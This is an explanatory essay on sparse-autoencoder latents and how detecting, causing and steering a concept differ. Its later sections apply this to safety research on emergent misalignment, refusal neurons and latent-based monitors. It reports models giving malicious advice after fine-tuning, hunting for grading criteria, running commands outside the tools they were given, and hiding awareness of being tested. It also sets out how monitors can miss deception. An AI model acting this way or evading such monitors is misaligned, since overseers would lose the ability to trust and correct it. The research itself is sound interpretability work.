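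## Whether a unit that detects a concept also produces it

Predicting what happens when a researcher steers a latent is a different task from explaining what the latent did on ordinary text. Some of the disagreement between rankings comes from mixing up such tasks, because someone who calls a unit important for bridges may be answering any of three questions:

- Detection: does the unit's activation signal that the text is about a bridge?
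- Contribution: did the unit help to cause this particular output?
- Production: can a researcher use the unit to make the model write about bridges?

Activation strength and contrast scores are evidence about detection, ablation is evidence about contribution, and steering is evidence about production. A unit can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. Suppose the model's logit for "bridge" is

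min(1, b) + 2p + 0d

Unit d is 1 when the text mentions a bridge and 0 otherwise. Unit b is 1 and unit p is 0 on every text.

| Unit | Signals the concept | Change in logit after zeroing | Change in logit after adding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| b | No | −1 | 0 |
| p | No | 0 | +2 |

Massive activations are a real case much like b, since the model needs them but their values carry almost no information about the text. Unit p looks more contrived, but *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes very similar latents in SAEs trained on a small synthetic network. The network had more features than dimensions, so it sometimes gave two features opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE learned one latent for the whole line. Because an SAE's activations can't be negative, the latent fired for only one of the two features, and zeroing it had no effect on the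 other. But forcing the latent to a negative value switched the second feature on, moving its output 143 to 310 times as much as the average of the other outputs. This happened with all five such pairs in two SAEs. Monitoring the latent would therefore never detect the second feature, even though the latent could be used to steer it.

### Reading directions and writing directions

An SAE detects a concept with its encoder and generates it with its decoder, according to *Steering LLMs?* (2026). Training connects the two parts only through the goal of reconstructing activations.

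The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for producing it even in a very simple case. Let c be 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, let n be unrelated noise, and suppose a layer has two activations:

x = c + n

y = n

The best detector is x − y, which equals c exactly. The difference of means between texts with and without the concept points along x alone, where noise partly hides the concept. But if later layers use only x, a step of length 1 along the difference of means raises the output by 1, while a step of the same length along x − y raises it by only 0.71 and also changes y. If later layers computed x − y instead, adding the detector's direction would work better.

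Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so that no direction would steer better just because it was applied more strongly. The best detector of truthfulness or sentiment ranked a random example with the concept above a random one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best closer to the difference of means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

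How well the best detector of a concept also steers the model depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did, but for sentiment it steered about as well. These results are for directions computed from labeled texts rather than single units, but they show that a direction can detect a concept very well and still be mediocre at steering the model.

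### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles, detecting a concept and producing it, for single latents in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They first applied the logit lens, which scores every token in the vocabulary by treating a latent's decoder direction as the model's final activations. The 20 highest-scoring tokens form the latent's token list.

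The input score measures whether the latent fires on the tokens in its own list. Arad and colleagues took 20 to 100 texts on which the latent fires strongly and found the token in each where it fires most:

input score = share of these tokens that are in the latent's list

The output score measures whether steering the latent makes the model predict a token in the list. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent's activation by ten times the largest activation of any latent on that prompt. They then took the listed token that the model ranked highest and computed

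P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with steering minus P without it. The first factor in P is almost 1 for a token near the top of the ranking, and P without steering is usually small because few of the listed tokens are likely after a neutral prompt. The score is therefore roughly the probability that steering gives to the latent's best token.

One latent in layer 8 fires on "primary" and has "primary" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered it moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with an ordinary sentence about a teacher. When they steered it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence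 about a girl with messy hair, and at a higher strength the model just repeated "hair".

Detecting a concept and producing it mostly happen in different layers. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents per layer, 6,800 in total. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Most latents scored close to zero on at least one measure. A few scored well on both, but these often produced words associated with the concept rather than its name. For example, steering a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

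The logit lens may cause part of this pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Input to Output* that a latent's token list in early layers often just repeats the tokens that activate it, while in late layers the list is closer to the effect of steering. An early latent would then tend to get a high input score and a low output score even if it strongly affected tokens outside its list.

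A low input score also doesn't show that a latent detects nothing. The "hair" latent must fire on something, perhaps on words that usually come just before "hair", but the score counts only tokens that the latent both fires on and promotes. A latent that fires on every mention of tourism and promotes the names of resorts would get an input score near zero.

### Does filtering by output score improve steering?

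AxBench is a benchmark that compares ways of steering a model towards a given concept. A language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it is related to the instruction, and a harmonic mean combines the three ratings. SAEs had done badly on this test, and Arad and colleagues suspected that the earlier work had simply steered the wrong latents. They repeated the test on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and dropped latents with low output scores:

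| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter nearly doubled the score at layer 20 and raised it by about a fifth at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly threefold, but they are comparing their filtered result with AxBench's published figure of 0.191 for layer 20. Their own test without a filter scored 0.293, so the filter accounts for only part of that difference. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored much higher, at 1.075.

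The filtered averages cover only the latents that passed. They show that the output score can identify latents that steer well, which is useful when there are several latents to choose from. But if the only latent for a concept fails the filter, filtering doesn't help steer towards that concept.

The benefit may also depend on the set-up. Liu, Li and colleagues tried the same filter on Gemma-2-2B and found no gain. The smaller model may not be the reason, because they used AxBench's standard procedure, which differs from Arad and colleagues' in its rating model, its instructions and how it sets the steering strength. They got better results by using a language model to pick latents suited to steering, based on descriptions of both what activates each latent and what it promotes. Across different numbers of retained latents, this improved the average score by 23% compared with no filter.

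Other output-based measures can work on the smaller model too. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised Gemma-2-2B's average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328. Testing effects on the output therefore seems a sound way to choose latents for steering, but it is still uncertain which test is best.

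The output score is a much weaker test of contribution. It uses a push far larger than most latents' normal activity, a single neutral prompt and a list of only 20 tokens. A high score shows that a strong push can make the model predict one of those tokens, but not that the latent ever caused such a prediction on ordinary text. A low score doesn't rule out effects on other tokens or in other contexts.

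### Detecting one thing and producing another

Liu, Li and colleagues used gentler interventions, in texts where the latent was already active, and looked at the tokens whose logits changed most. They had a language model describe what activates each latent and what it promotes when strengthened, then tested the descriptions. Both descriptions passed for 215 latents in Gemma-2-2B, but only 29% of these detected and promoted the same concept.

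For 64% of the latents, the concept they fire on and the concept they promote were different but related. For example, a latent that fires on tourism promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia", and one that fires on currencies promotes "Somalia", "Iraqi" and "Mexican". The remaining 7% had no clear connection. One of these fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

The exact percentages depend on judgments about when two concepts are the same. Two researchers who sorted a sample of 40 latents into the three groups agreed on only 70% of them. Still, latents like the one that fires on tourism and produces place names are hard to describe as simply detectors or simply producers. Calling that one "the tourism latent" would correctly describe when it fires but mislead readers about what it does.

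### One latent at several strengths

The concept that a latent produces can also change with the steering strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a label by steering one latent at one strength, which tests only one of many possible combinations. They varied the strength, steered several latents together and compared the results with random directions.

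One experiment used a latent in Qwen3-1.7B for which the texts that activate it most strongly contain disclaimers like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". The experiment added a multiple of the latent's decoder direction at every token while the model answered questions such as "Are you sentient?" For scale, the activation vectors at this layer have an average length of about 1,577.

| Multiple added | Answers with a disclaimer |
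|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% |
| −500 | 73% |
| 0 | 88% |
| +500 | 34% |
| +1000 | 0% |

Adding the latent's direction made disclaimers rarer, which should not have happened if the latent simply produced them. At +500, the model instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. Common automatic checks missed this repetition because they detect very short answers or a single word repeated many times, and the model repeated whole phrases.

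A latent with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. Subtracting 200 times its direction reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share written in a "we" voice from 6% to 100%. The text was as varied as without steering. Subtracting the direction should reduce disclaimers if the label is right, so only the "we" voice was unexpected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen and found no other coherent change of voice. The label can be wrong about what a latent produces at some strengths, but this study can't establish how often.

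### Three latents together and a random control

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then combined the disclaimer latent in Qwen with two others, labeled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Subtracting any one of their directions, multiplied by 500, left a tomato soup recipe and instructions for changing a tire intact. Subtracting all three together made the model write text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+". A strict search for such codes found them in 7 of 72 answers.

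The three directions are nearly perpendicular, so pushing along all of them moves the activations by about 955, compared with 500 for one direction. Perhaps any push of that size would break the recipe. The control used pushes along 50 random directions with a multiple of 1,000, which changed the activation vectors' length and angle by about the same amount as the three combined pushes.

| Push | Answers with placeholder codes |
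|---|---|
| Three latents together, −500 each | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| Philosophy latent alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three latents, −500 each | 0 of 360 (0%) |

The size of the push therefore doesn't explain the codes. The last row shows a test of whether any three latents would produce them, using sets that are active on ordinary text and give a push of the same size. These sets did more damage to the answers than the original three by the standard checks, but none produced the codes.

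In all three models tested, pushing along latents' directions damaged unrelated answers in ways that random pushes of the same size mostly did not. The evidence that the latents matter jointly is less consistent. When the researchers subtracted latents' directions in Llama-3.1-8B, one latent did about as much damage as the set of three if the push was the same size, so in that case the size of the push may explain the difference between one latent and three.

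Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three latents in Qwen are individually replaceable but jointly necessary for writing meaningful content. This resembles the redundancy that joint ablation can reveal, but they subtracted a fixed amount at every token, whether or not the latent was active there, instead of ablating the latents. Latents chosen because they fire on philosophical answers are probably weakly active or inactive in most of a soup recipe, where zeroing them would do little or nothing. The result shows that pushing the activations far in this combined direction breaks the recipe. To show that the model needs the latents to write a recipe, the researchers would have to zero all three and see whether the codes still appear.

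### Detectors that act through later units

A unit that detects a concept in an early layer may still affect the next word by passing information to later units. Its indirect effect could therefore be large even if its direct effect is zero. Duan notes that a small push along a latent's decoder direction should change the later latents whose gradients line up with that direction. This can happen even if the logit lens shows nothing of interest.

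The "primary" latent seems to fit this description. When Arad and colleagues steered it strongly, the model behaved as if it had just read the word "primary" and predicted a word that often comes next, "school". The latent's output score was near zero because steering it didn't produce the word it detects, but it could still affect the output. Arad and colleagues suggest that latents in the middle layers, where both scores are low, may play intermediate roles.

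The output score includes indirect effects, because the model runs all its later layers after the push. But it misses effects on tokens outside the list and effects that need a particular context. Latents involved in copying are an example of the latter. The copied word differs from prompt to prompt, so no fixed list could contain it. Hoang and colleagues call such latents pointer-like, as opposed to value-like latents, which are tied to stable facts such as which country a city is in. The logit changes from removing pointer-like latents were mostly scattered in many directions, while those from removing value-like latents more often fell within a few shared directions. Yet removing sets of pointer-like latents badly damaged the model's accuracy on several tasks.

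This reply shows that a weak direct effect isn't enough to call a unit idle. But without a test, it could excuse any detector, including one that later layers ignore completely. The way to tell the two apart is to ablate the detector on natural text and trace what changes. For the "primary" latent, a researcher could use prompts like "Her daughter goes to the local primary", where the latent fires at its usual strength, and proceed as follows:

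1. Zero the latent and measure the change in the logit for "school" and in the whole output distribution, at this token and later ones. Compare this with random changes of the same size.
2. Record which later latents changed.
3. Zero the first latent again, but hold those later latents at their original values.
4. Zero the first latent together with others that detect the same word, in case they can substitute for it.

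| What the latent does | Zero it alone | Zero it, hold later latents fixed | Zero it with similar latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change | Same as zeroing only the others |
| Acts directly | "School" falls | "School" still falls | "School" falls |
| Acts through later latents | "School" falls | Little or no fall | "School" falls |
| Duplicates other latents | Little change | Little change | "School" falls by more than the separate effects add up to |

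If "school" still falls in the third step, the effect may be direct, or it may pass through parts of the later activations that the later SAE fails to reconstruct. Holding the full outputs of the later attention and feed-forward blocks fixed would distinguish the two. If none of the ablations changes anything, the researcher can conclude only that the latent had no effect on the prompts and outputs tested, and should also try texts where the word "primary" matters much later, such as a question about which kind of school the daughter attends.

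## What the disagreement means for finding safety-relevant features

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI searched a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for the source of emergent misalignment. When developers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset) to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, it can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

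### OpenAI's search for misaligned personas

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, combined a quick ranking with a slow test:

1. They ran GPT-4o and nine misaligned versions of it on 44 prompts that can bring out malicious answers.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
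3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and had another model grade the answers.
4. For the most promising latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest latent fires on quotes from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened this tendency.

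The activation ranking produced a useful shortlist but ordered it poorly. The ten latents ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, so testing only the top nine would have found none of them.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) made a similar shortlist for each of three smaller models, taking the 200 latents whose activation shifted most, and steered a random 50 of them at several strengths. At the best strength for each latent, the share of coherent but misaligned answers averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen. For latents chosen from the same pool for their meaning, it averaged 4.63% in Gemma 2, 2.22% in Llama and 3.28% in Qwen. A large shift in activation is therefore weak evidence that a latent can cause misalignment, and reading the latents' labels helps identify the ones that can.

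The main weakness of this design is that nobody tests latents outside the shortlist. Wang and colleagues steered with only 0.05% of the latents in the dictionary. Fine-tuning could make later layers more sensitive to a latent without changing how strongly it fires. That latent might then become an important cause of misalignment even though its activation difference stayed at zero.

The shortlist also left out every latent whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, tested the 1,000 latents with the largest falls. The latent that fell most is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding its direction brought misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in all the misaligned models, the best result in either search. Two of the ten latents that best restored good behavior ranked 860th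 and 950th, so a longer list would probably have found more.

Many of these latents repaired the misaligned models when added back, but did little to misalign the original GPT-4o when subtracted. A test that only checked whether a latent could cause misalignment would have missed some of the latents that were best at reversing it.

### Ranking latents by attribution difference

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced the activation ranking with one based on gradients. They first studied a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They chose prompts that the model sometimes answered well and sometimes maliciously, and collected 35 pairs of completions, each pair from the same prompt.

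For each latent, they used attribution with a mean baseline to estimate how much it raised the log probability of each completion. They then computed

attribution difference = attribution for the misaligned completion − attribution for the aligned completion

They averaged this over the prompt's tokens and the pairs, and kept the 100 latents with the largest values. Here are two invented latents on one prompt. Each slope is the change in a completion's log probability when the latent's activation rises by one.

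| Latent | Activation above average | Slope, misaligned completion | Slope, aligned completion | Attribution difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9 |
| B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

Latent B is more active than latent A, but it makes both completions more likely, perhaps because it helps the model write fluent English. Subtracting the effect on one completion from the effect on the other removes this shared part. Latent A ranks higher because it makes the misaligned completion more likely relative to the aligned one.

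Both completions follow the same prompt, so each latent's activations on the prompt are identical in the two cases, and the whole difference comes from the gradient. Comparing activations on the prompt tokens would show a difference of zero for every latent.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used steering to test each of the 100 latents chosen by attribution. They subtracted the latent's direction from the misaligned model or added it to a separate model without the behavior, then had GPT-5 grade the new answers. They did the same for the 100 latents whose activation differed most between the two models. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the models towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

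The second case was a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. Using 148 pairs of completions, Dupre la Tour and Mossing again found that the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behavior, with a larger average effect.

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both cases. It also caused the bad behavior more strongly than any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the first model had shown no misalignment before steering.

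The texts that activate this latent most strongly are long political arguments about policy, government and ideology. Someone who looked only at those texts might label it "political commentary" and ignore it. Steering with it makes the model write provocative, aggressive and often violent rhetoric, and the tokens it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil". Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore call it the "provocative" latent.

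The comparison doesn't isolate the ranking method, because the two shortlists were built from different data. The attribution list used one model and completions already sorted into good and bad, while the activation list used the difference between two models, without that sorting. Some of attribution's advantage may come from the sorted completions rather than the gradient.

A fairer test would use one model and the same pairs for both lists. Researchers could rank latents by how much their activations differ between the tokens of the two completions, rank them again by attribution on those tokens, and steer with the top 100 from each ranking. Needing only one model is still a practical advantage, because an auditor may not have a well-behaved version of the model to compare with.

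Shortlists produced by attribution also need testing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared three attribution methods on a sentiment task. In one of its two set-ups, the methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but corresponded poorly to the effects of intervening on the latents. The result covers only one task, model and SAE layer, but it suggests that agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

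### Refusals and safety neurons

Attribution can also suggest why a model refuses a request. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a question about making methamphetamine and started the answer with "I". The latent with the highest attribution for the next word, "cannot", also fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. Templeton and colleagues offer its score as evidence that recognizing harm contributes to the refusal. Ablating the latent on the same prompt would test whether it has this effect.

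Most studies of "safety neurons" start from activations. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes two common selection methods. One compares each neuron's activation in models with and without safety training. The other compares how often each neuron fires on harmful and harmless requests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used the first method on versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations changed most during safety training, between 3% and 6% of each model's neurons. They then ran the version without safety training, replacing these neurons' activations with values from the safety-trained version at every token. This recovered more than 90% of the safety-trained version's performance on their safety measure. Doing the same with 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect.

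Patching in the values that neurons take after safety training is a causal test, but random neurons are a weak control. Patching a neuron that safety training hardly changed has little effect on the model. In Llama 2, only 876 of about 341,000 neurons had a change score above 0.1, so the random neurons mostly received tiny edits. A better control would make equally large edits to random neurons. The experiment shows that changes to a small share of neurons account for most of the improvement in safety, but it can't show that any single neuron is important.

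The name "safety neurons" may also be too narrow. About 15,000 of them were also among the neurons that changed most when Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful. In all three models, patching these neurons from the helpful version into the safe version made the safe version more helpful and less safe.

*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) used interventions to select neurons as well as to test them. It scored each neuron by how much intervening on it shifted the model's internal representation, then discarded neurons that also mattered for ordinary text. Ablating the remaining neurons made attacks succeed much more often, while the control ablation had a negligible effect.

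Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested neurons one at a time in ten models that process both text and images. Each model has about a million candidates, so they worked in stages:

1. They compared each neuron's activation on harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model.
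2. They replaced a candidate's activation with its average on harmless requests, and measured how much less likely the model was to begin a refusal.
3. They compared this with the effect of patching 300 control neurons, and kept only candidates whose effect was large by that standard.
4. They held the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, looking for backups.

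This confirmed 48 to 130 neurons per model. Ablating them together lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests of the same kind, and by 2 to 21 points on a different dataset. The first round found only 38–78% of the final set, so a single pass would have missed many neurons that mattered once others were ablated.

The outcome measure leaves some doubt even here. In some models, ablation mostly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and had much less effect on whether the model refused. Li and colleagues used a language model to judge the refusals in their main results, but selected the neurons by the probability of those phrases.

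### Deception and evaluation awareness

Safety tests can be misleading if a model behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes experiments that inhibit the model's representations of evaluation awareness. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that latents related to evaluations had become more active during training. Steering with these latents, and with directions computed from contrasting prompts, reduced how often the model mentioned being in a test. These experiments causally test what the model says about evaluations, but a model could stop mentioning a test and still recognize it.

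Anthropic used latents to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, according to the model's April 2026 system card. It selected them mainly with contrasting pairs of examples for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and evaluation awareness. It then recorded each latent's maximum activation on each transcript and flagged transcripts where that maximum reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

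In one flagged transcript, a latent labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active while the model found a way to run commands outside the tools it had been given. The monitor was useful in these cases whether or not the latents helped cause the behavior.

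In a separate investigation of destructive actions, Anthropic did use steering to test causal effects. Steering with latents related to breaking rules made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. Anthropic suggests that these latents can inhibit an action by making the violation more salient, which leads the model to be cautious or refuse. Suppressing every latent that fires during bad behavior could therefore make the behavior worse.

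### Choosing evidence for a monitor, an explanation or a fix

Detection, contribution and production matter to different degrees depending on what researchers want to do.

A monitor may need only a reliable detector. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from neuron activations at the end of a prompt whether the model's answer would be harmful. On four other datasets, it was right 79.4% of the time using 1,500 safety neurons and 78.8% of the time using 1,500 random neurons. Patching the random neurons had no measurable effect on safety, but they carried almost as much information about harm. The gap was larger when the classifier used only 150 neurons, with 77.8% accuracy for safety neurons and 75.0% for random ones.

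There is still an argument for monitoring latents that cause a behavior. If a model needs a latent to deceive, it can't deceive without using it. A latent that only tends to fire during deception could stop doing so after further training, and the monitor would then miss the deception. But a monitor on a causal latent could also miss deception if the model has other ways to produce it, so developers would need to keep checking either kind of monitor.

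Explaining a behavior requires evidence that the latent contributed to it on natural inputs. Steering results show that a researcher can use the provocative latent to cause misalignment, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing didn't report a test of whether it caused the original 35 misaligned completions. Such a test could replace the latent's activation with its average and measure whether those completions became less likely than the aligned ones.

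A fix needs to be tested for its effect on the behavior, because neither good detection nor a large edit guarantees control over it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing the latents that best matched the truth probe changed fewer answers than removing latents that were both aligned with the probe and active, even though the first edit was more than twice as large.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found latents and used them to prevent emergent misalignment. They shortlisted latents whose average activation rose or fell most during misaligned fine-tuning, then selected those that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. Finally, they compared the remaining latents at the strongest setting that kept incoherent answers within a fixed limit.

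They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on the selected latents. For a latent that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

penalty = max(0, activation in the new model − activation in the original model)²

If the original activation is 2, an activation of 5 incurs a penalty of 9, while an activation of 1 incurs none. For latents that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies to activations below the original instead. At one setting, the penalty cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of fine-tuning data. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the fine-tuning task fell by about 4%.

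That is strong evidence that the fix works in those conditions, but misalignment returned with prolonged fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had begun to use other latents or layers. So a developer can't assume that blocking a known cause will keep working as training continues.

### Deceiving and reading about deception

Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A latent for deception may fire even when the model isn't deceiving its user, such as when it reads a spy novel, writes dialogue for a con artist or refuses to help with fraud.

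Contrast scores can easily confuse the topic with the behavior. Suppose one latent responds to stories about deception and another fires when the model lies:

| Model's answer | Topic latent | Lying latent |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, about the weather | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, about a spy novel | 8 | 0 |
| A lie, about the weather | 0 | 5 |
| A lie, about a spy novel | 8 | 5 |

If a researcher compares honest answers about the weather with lies about spy novels, the topic latent scores 8 and the lying latent scores 5, so the wrong latent ranks first. When the lies and honest answers are about the same topic, the topic latent scores 0 and the lying latent still scores 5.

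The first stage of Li and colleagues' search has this problem. They intended their labels to capture the model's behavior rather than its input, but they compared refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so a neuron that merely detects harmful text would score well. Their patching test could later reject that neuron, but by then it might have displaced a neuron specific to refusing from the shortlist. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid this by comparing different answers to the same prompt.

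Anthropic dealt with the problem after selecting its latents, by removing groups of transcripts in which the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. This works for a monitor whose alerts people review, but it would be too late for a system that automatically stopped the model whenever a deception latent fired.

### Rare behaviors and null results

Rare behaviors make every method harder to use. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 completions, collecting 35 examples takes about 350,000 completions. Averages can also hide the relevant latent. A latent that fires at 30 on one transcript in 10,000 and at zero on the rest averages 0.003, far below an irrelevant latent that always fires at 0.1. Anthropic takes the maximum on each transcript, which keeps the spike visible.

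A monitor for rare behavior produces many false alarms. Suppose a monitor based on one latent flags 1% of a million transcripts, and the behavior occurs in one of every 100,000. Even if the monitor catches every case, only 10 of its 10,000 alerts are real.

Activation has an advantage over causal tests when the behavior hasn't appeared yet, because a causal test needs an outcome to measure. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. When they repeated the first stage of their search using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were all among the top 100.

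Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehavior looked like, could reproduce it often, and had models from before and after brief fine-tuning. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior in a newly trained model might have none of these advantages.

If a search finds no latent for deception, the model may still have one. The ranking may have excluded it, another latent may have compensated when researchers ablated it, or the SAE may have failed to learn it. The prompts may also have produced too little deception to study.

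Li and colleagues repeated their search with harmful images and a neutral text request, and found no safety neurons in two models. The reason for finding none matters. One of the models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, refused only 5.7% of these requests, so there were few refusals for safety neurons to explain, and Li and colleagues rightly call that result uninformative.

The other model, Gemma-4-31B, refused most of the requests, but the search using images also found no neurons. When Li and colleagues ablated the 123 neurons they had found using harmful text, refusals of harmful images fell by 26.4 percentage points. This test used images from a different dataset but the same text request. The model therefore had individual neurons that mattered as a group, and the image search missed them.

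How much a null result should change a researcher's mind depends on how often the method finds latents that do exist. Suppose the researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has a latent that causes deception. If the search would find it 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. Researchers can estimate the success rate by training a behavior into a model and checking whether the search finds latents that control it. This estimate would probably be optimistic, because a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that developed naturally.

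### A staged search

A practical search would use quick rankings to choose candidates and save the slower tests for the claims researchers want to make.

1. **Collect examples.** Define the behavior and gather completions that do and don't show it, preferably in response to the same prompts. Include harmless text about the topic, and set half of the examples aside for testing. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 completions, finding 100 examples takes about 100,000 completions, which may cost more than everything else.

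2. **Make several shortlists.** Combine the top latents by attribution difference, by contrast score, and by rises and falls in activation if there is an earlier model to compare with. Leave out latents that mainly represent massive activations. Attribution for 148 pairs takes one forward and one backward pass for each of the 296 completions. Ablating all 2 million latents separately on the same completions would take 592 million forward passes.

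3. **Sample latents outside the shortlists.** This can reveal a badly chosen shortlist, but it can't rule out rare causes. If a researcher tests 300 random latents and finds no effect, up to about 1% of the others could still have one (with 95% confidence). In a dictionary of 2.1 million, that is 21,000 latents.

4. **For a monitor, test detection.** Run the candidates on the held-out examples and on a large sample of ordinary use, then measure missed cases and false alarms. This needs only forward passes, but people or other models must review the alerts for as long as the monitor runs.

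5. **For an explanation, ablate the candidates.** Measure how much each ablation changes the probability of the held-out completions, and compare it with random edits of the same size. Testing 500 latents on 100 completions takes 50,000 forward passes, plus the controls. Before discarding latents with no effect, ablate them in groups in case they duplicate each other. Then hold the confirmed latents at their normal averages and search again for backups, which costs about as much as the first search.

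6. **For a fix, test the proposed change.** Start from the full shortlist, because a latent that is inactive during bad behavior may still be a good remedy, as the assistant persona latent was. Steering with 1,000 latents on 44 prompts takes 44,000 answers at one strength. Testing the best 20 at five strengths in both directions takes another 8,800, and random directions of the same size add as many again. Someone also has to check that the model still writes coherently and performs its ordinary tasks.

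7. **Repeat the tests on new data and after further training.** In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Li and colleagues found one neuron whose ablation lowered refusals of harmful images by 40 percentage points on the original kind of data and had no effect on another dataset. Retesting a few confirmed latents takes little compute, but if they no longer work, the developer has to repeat the search.
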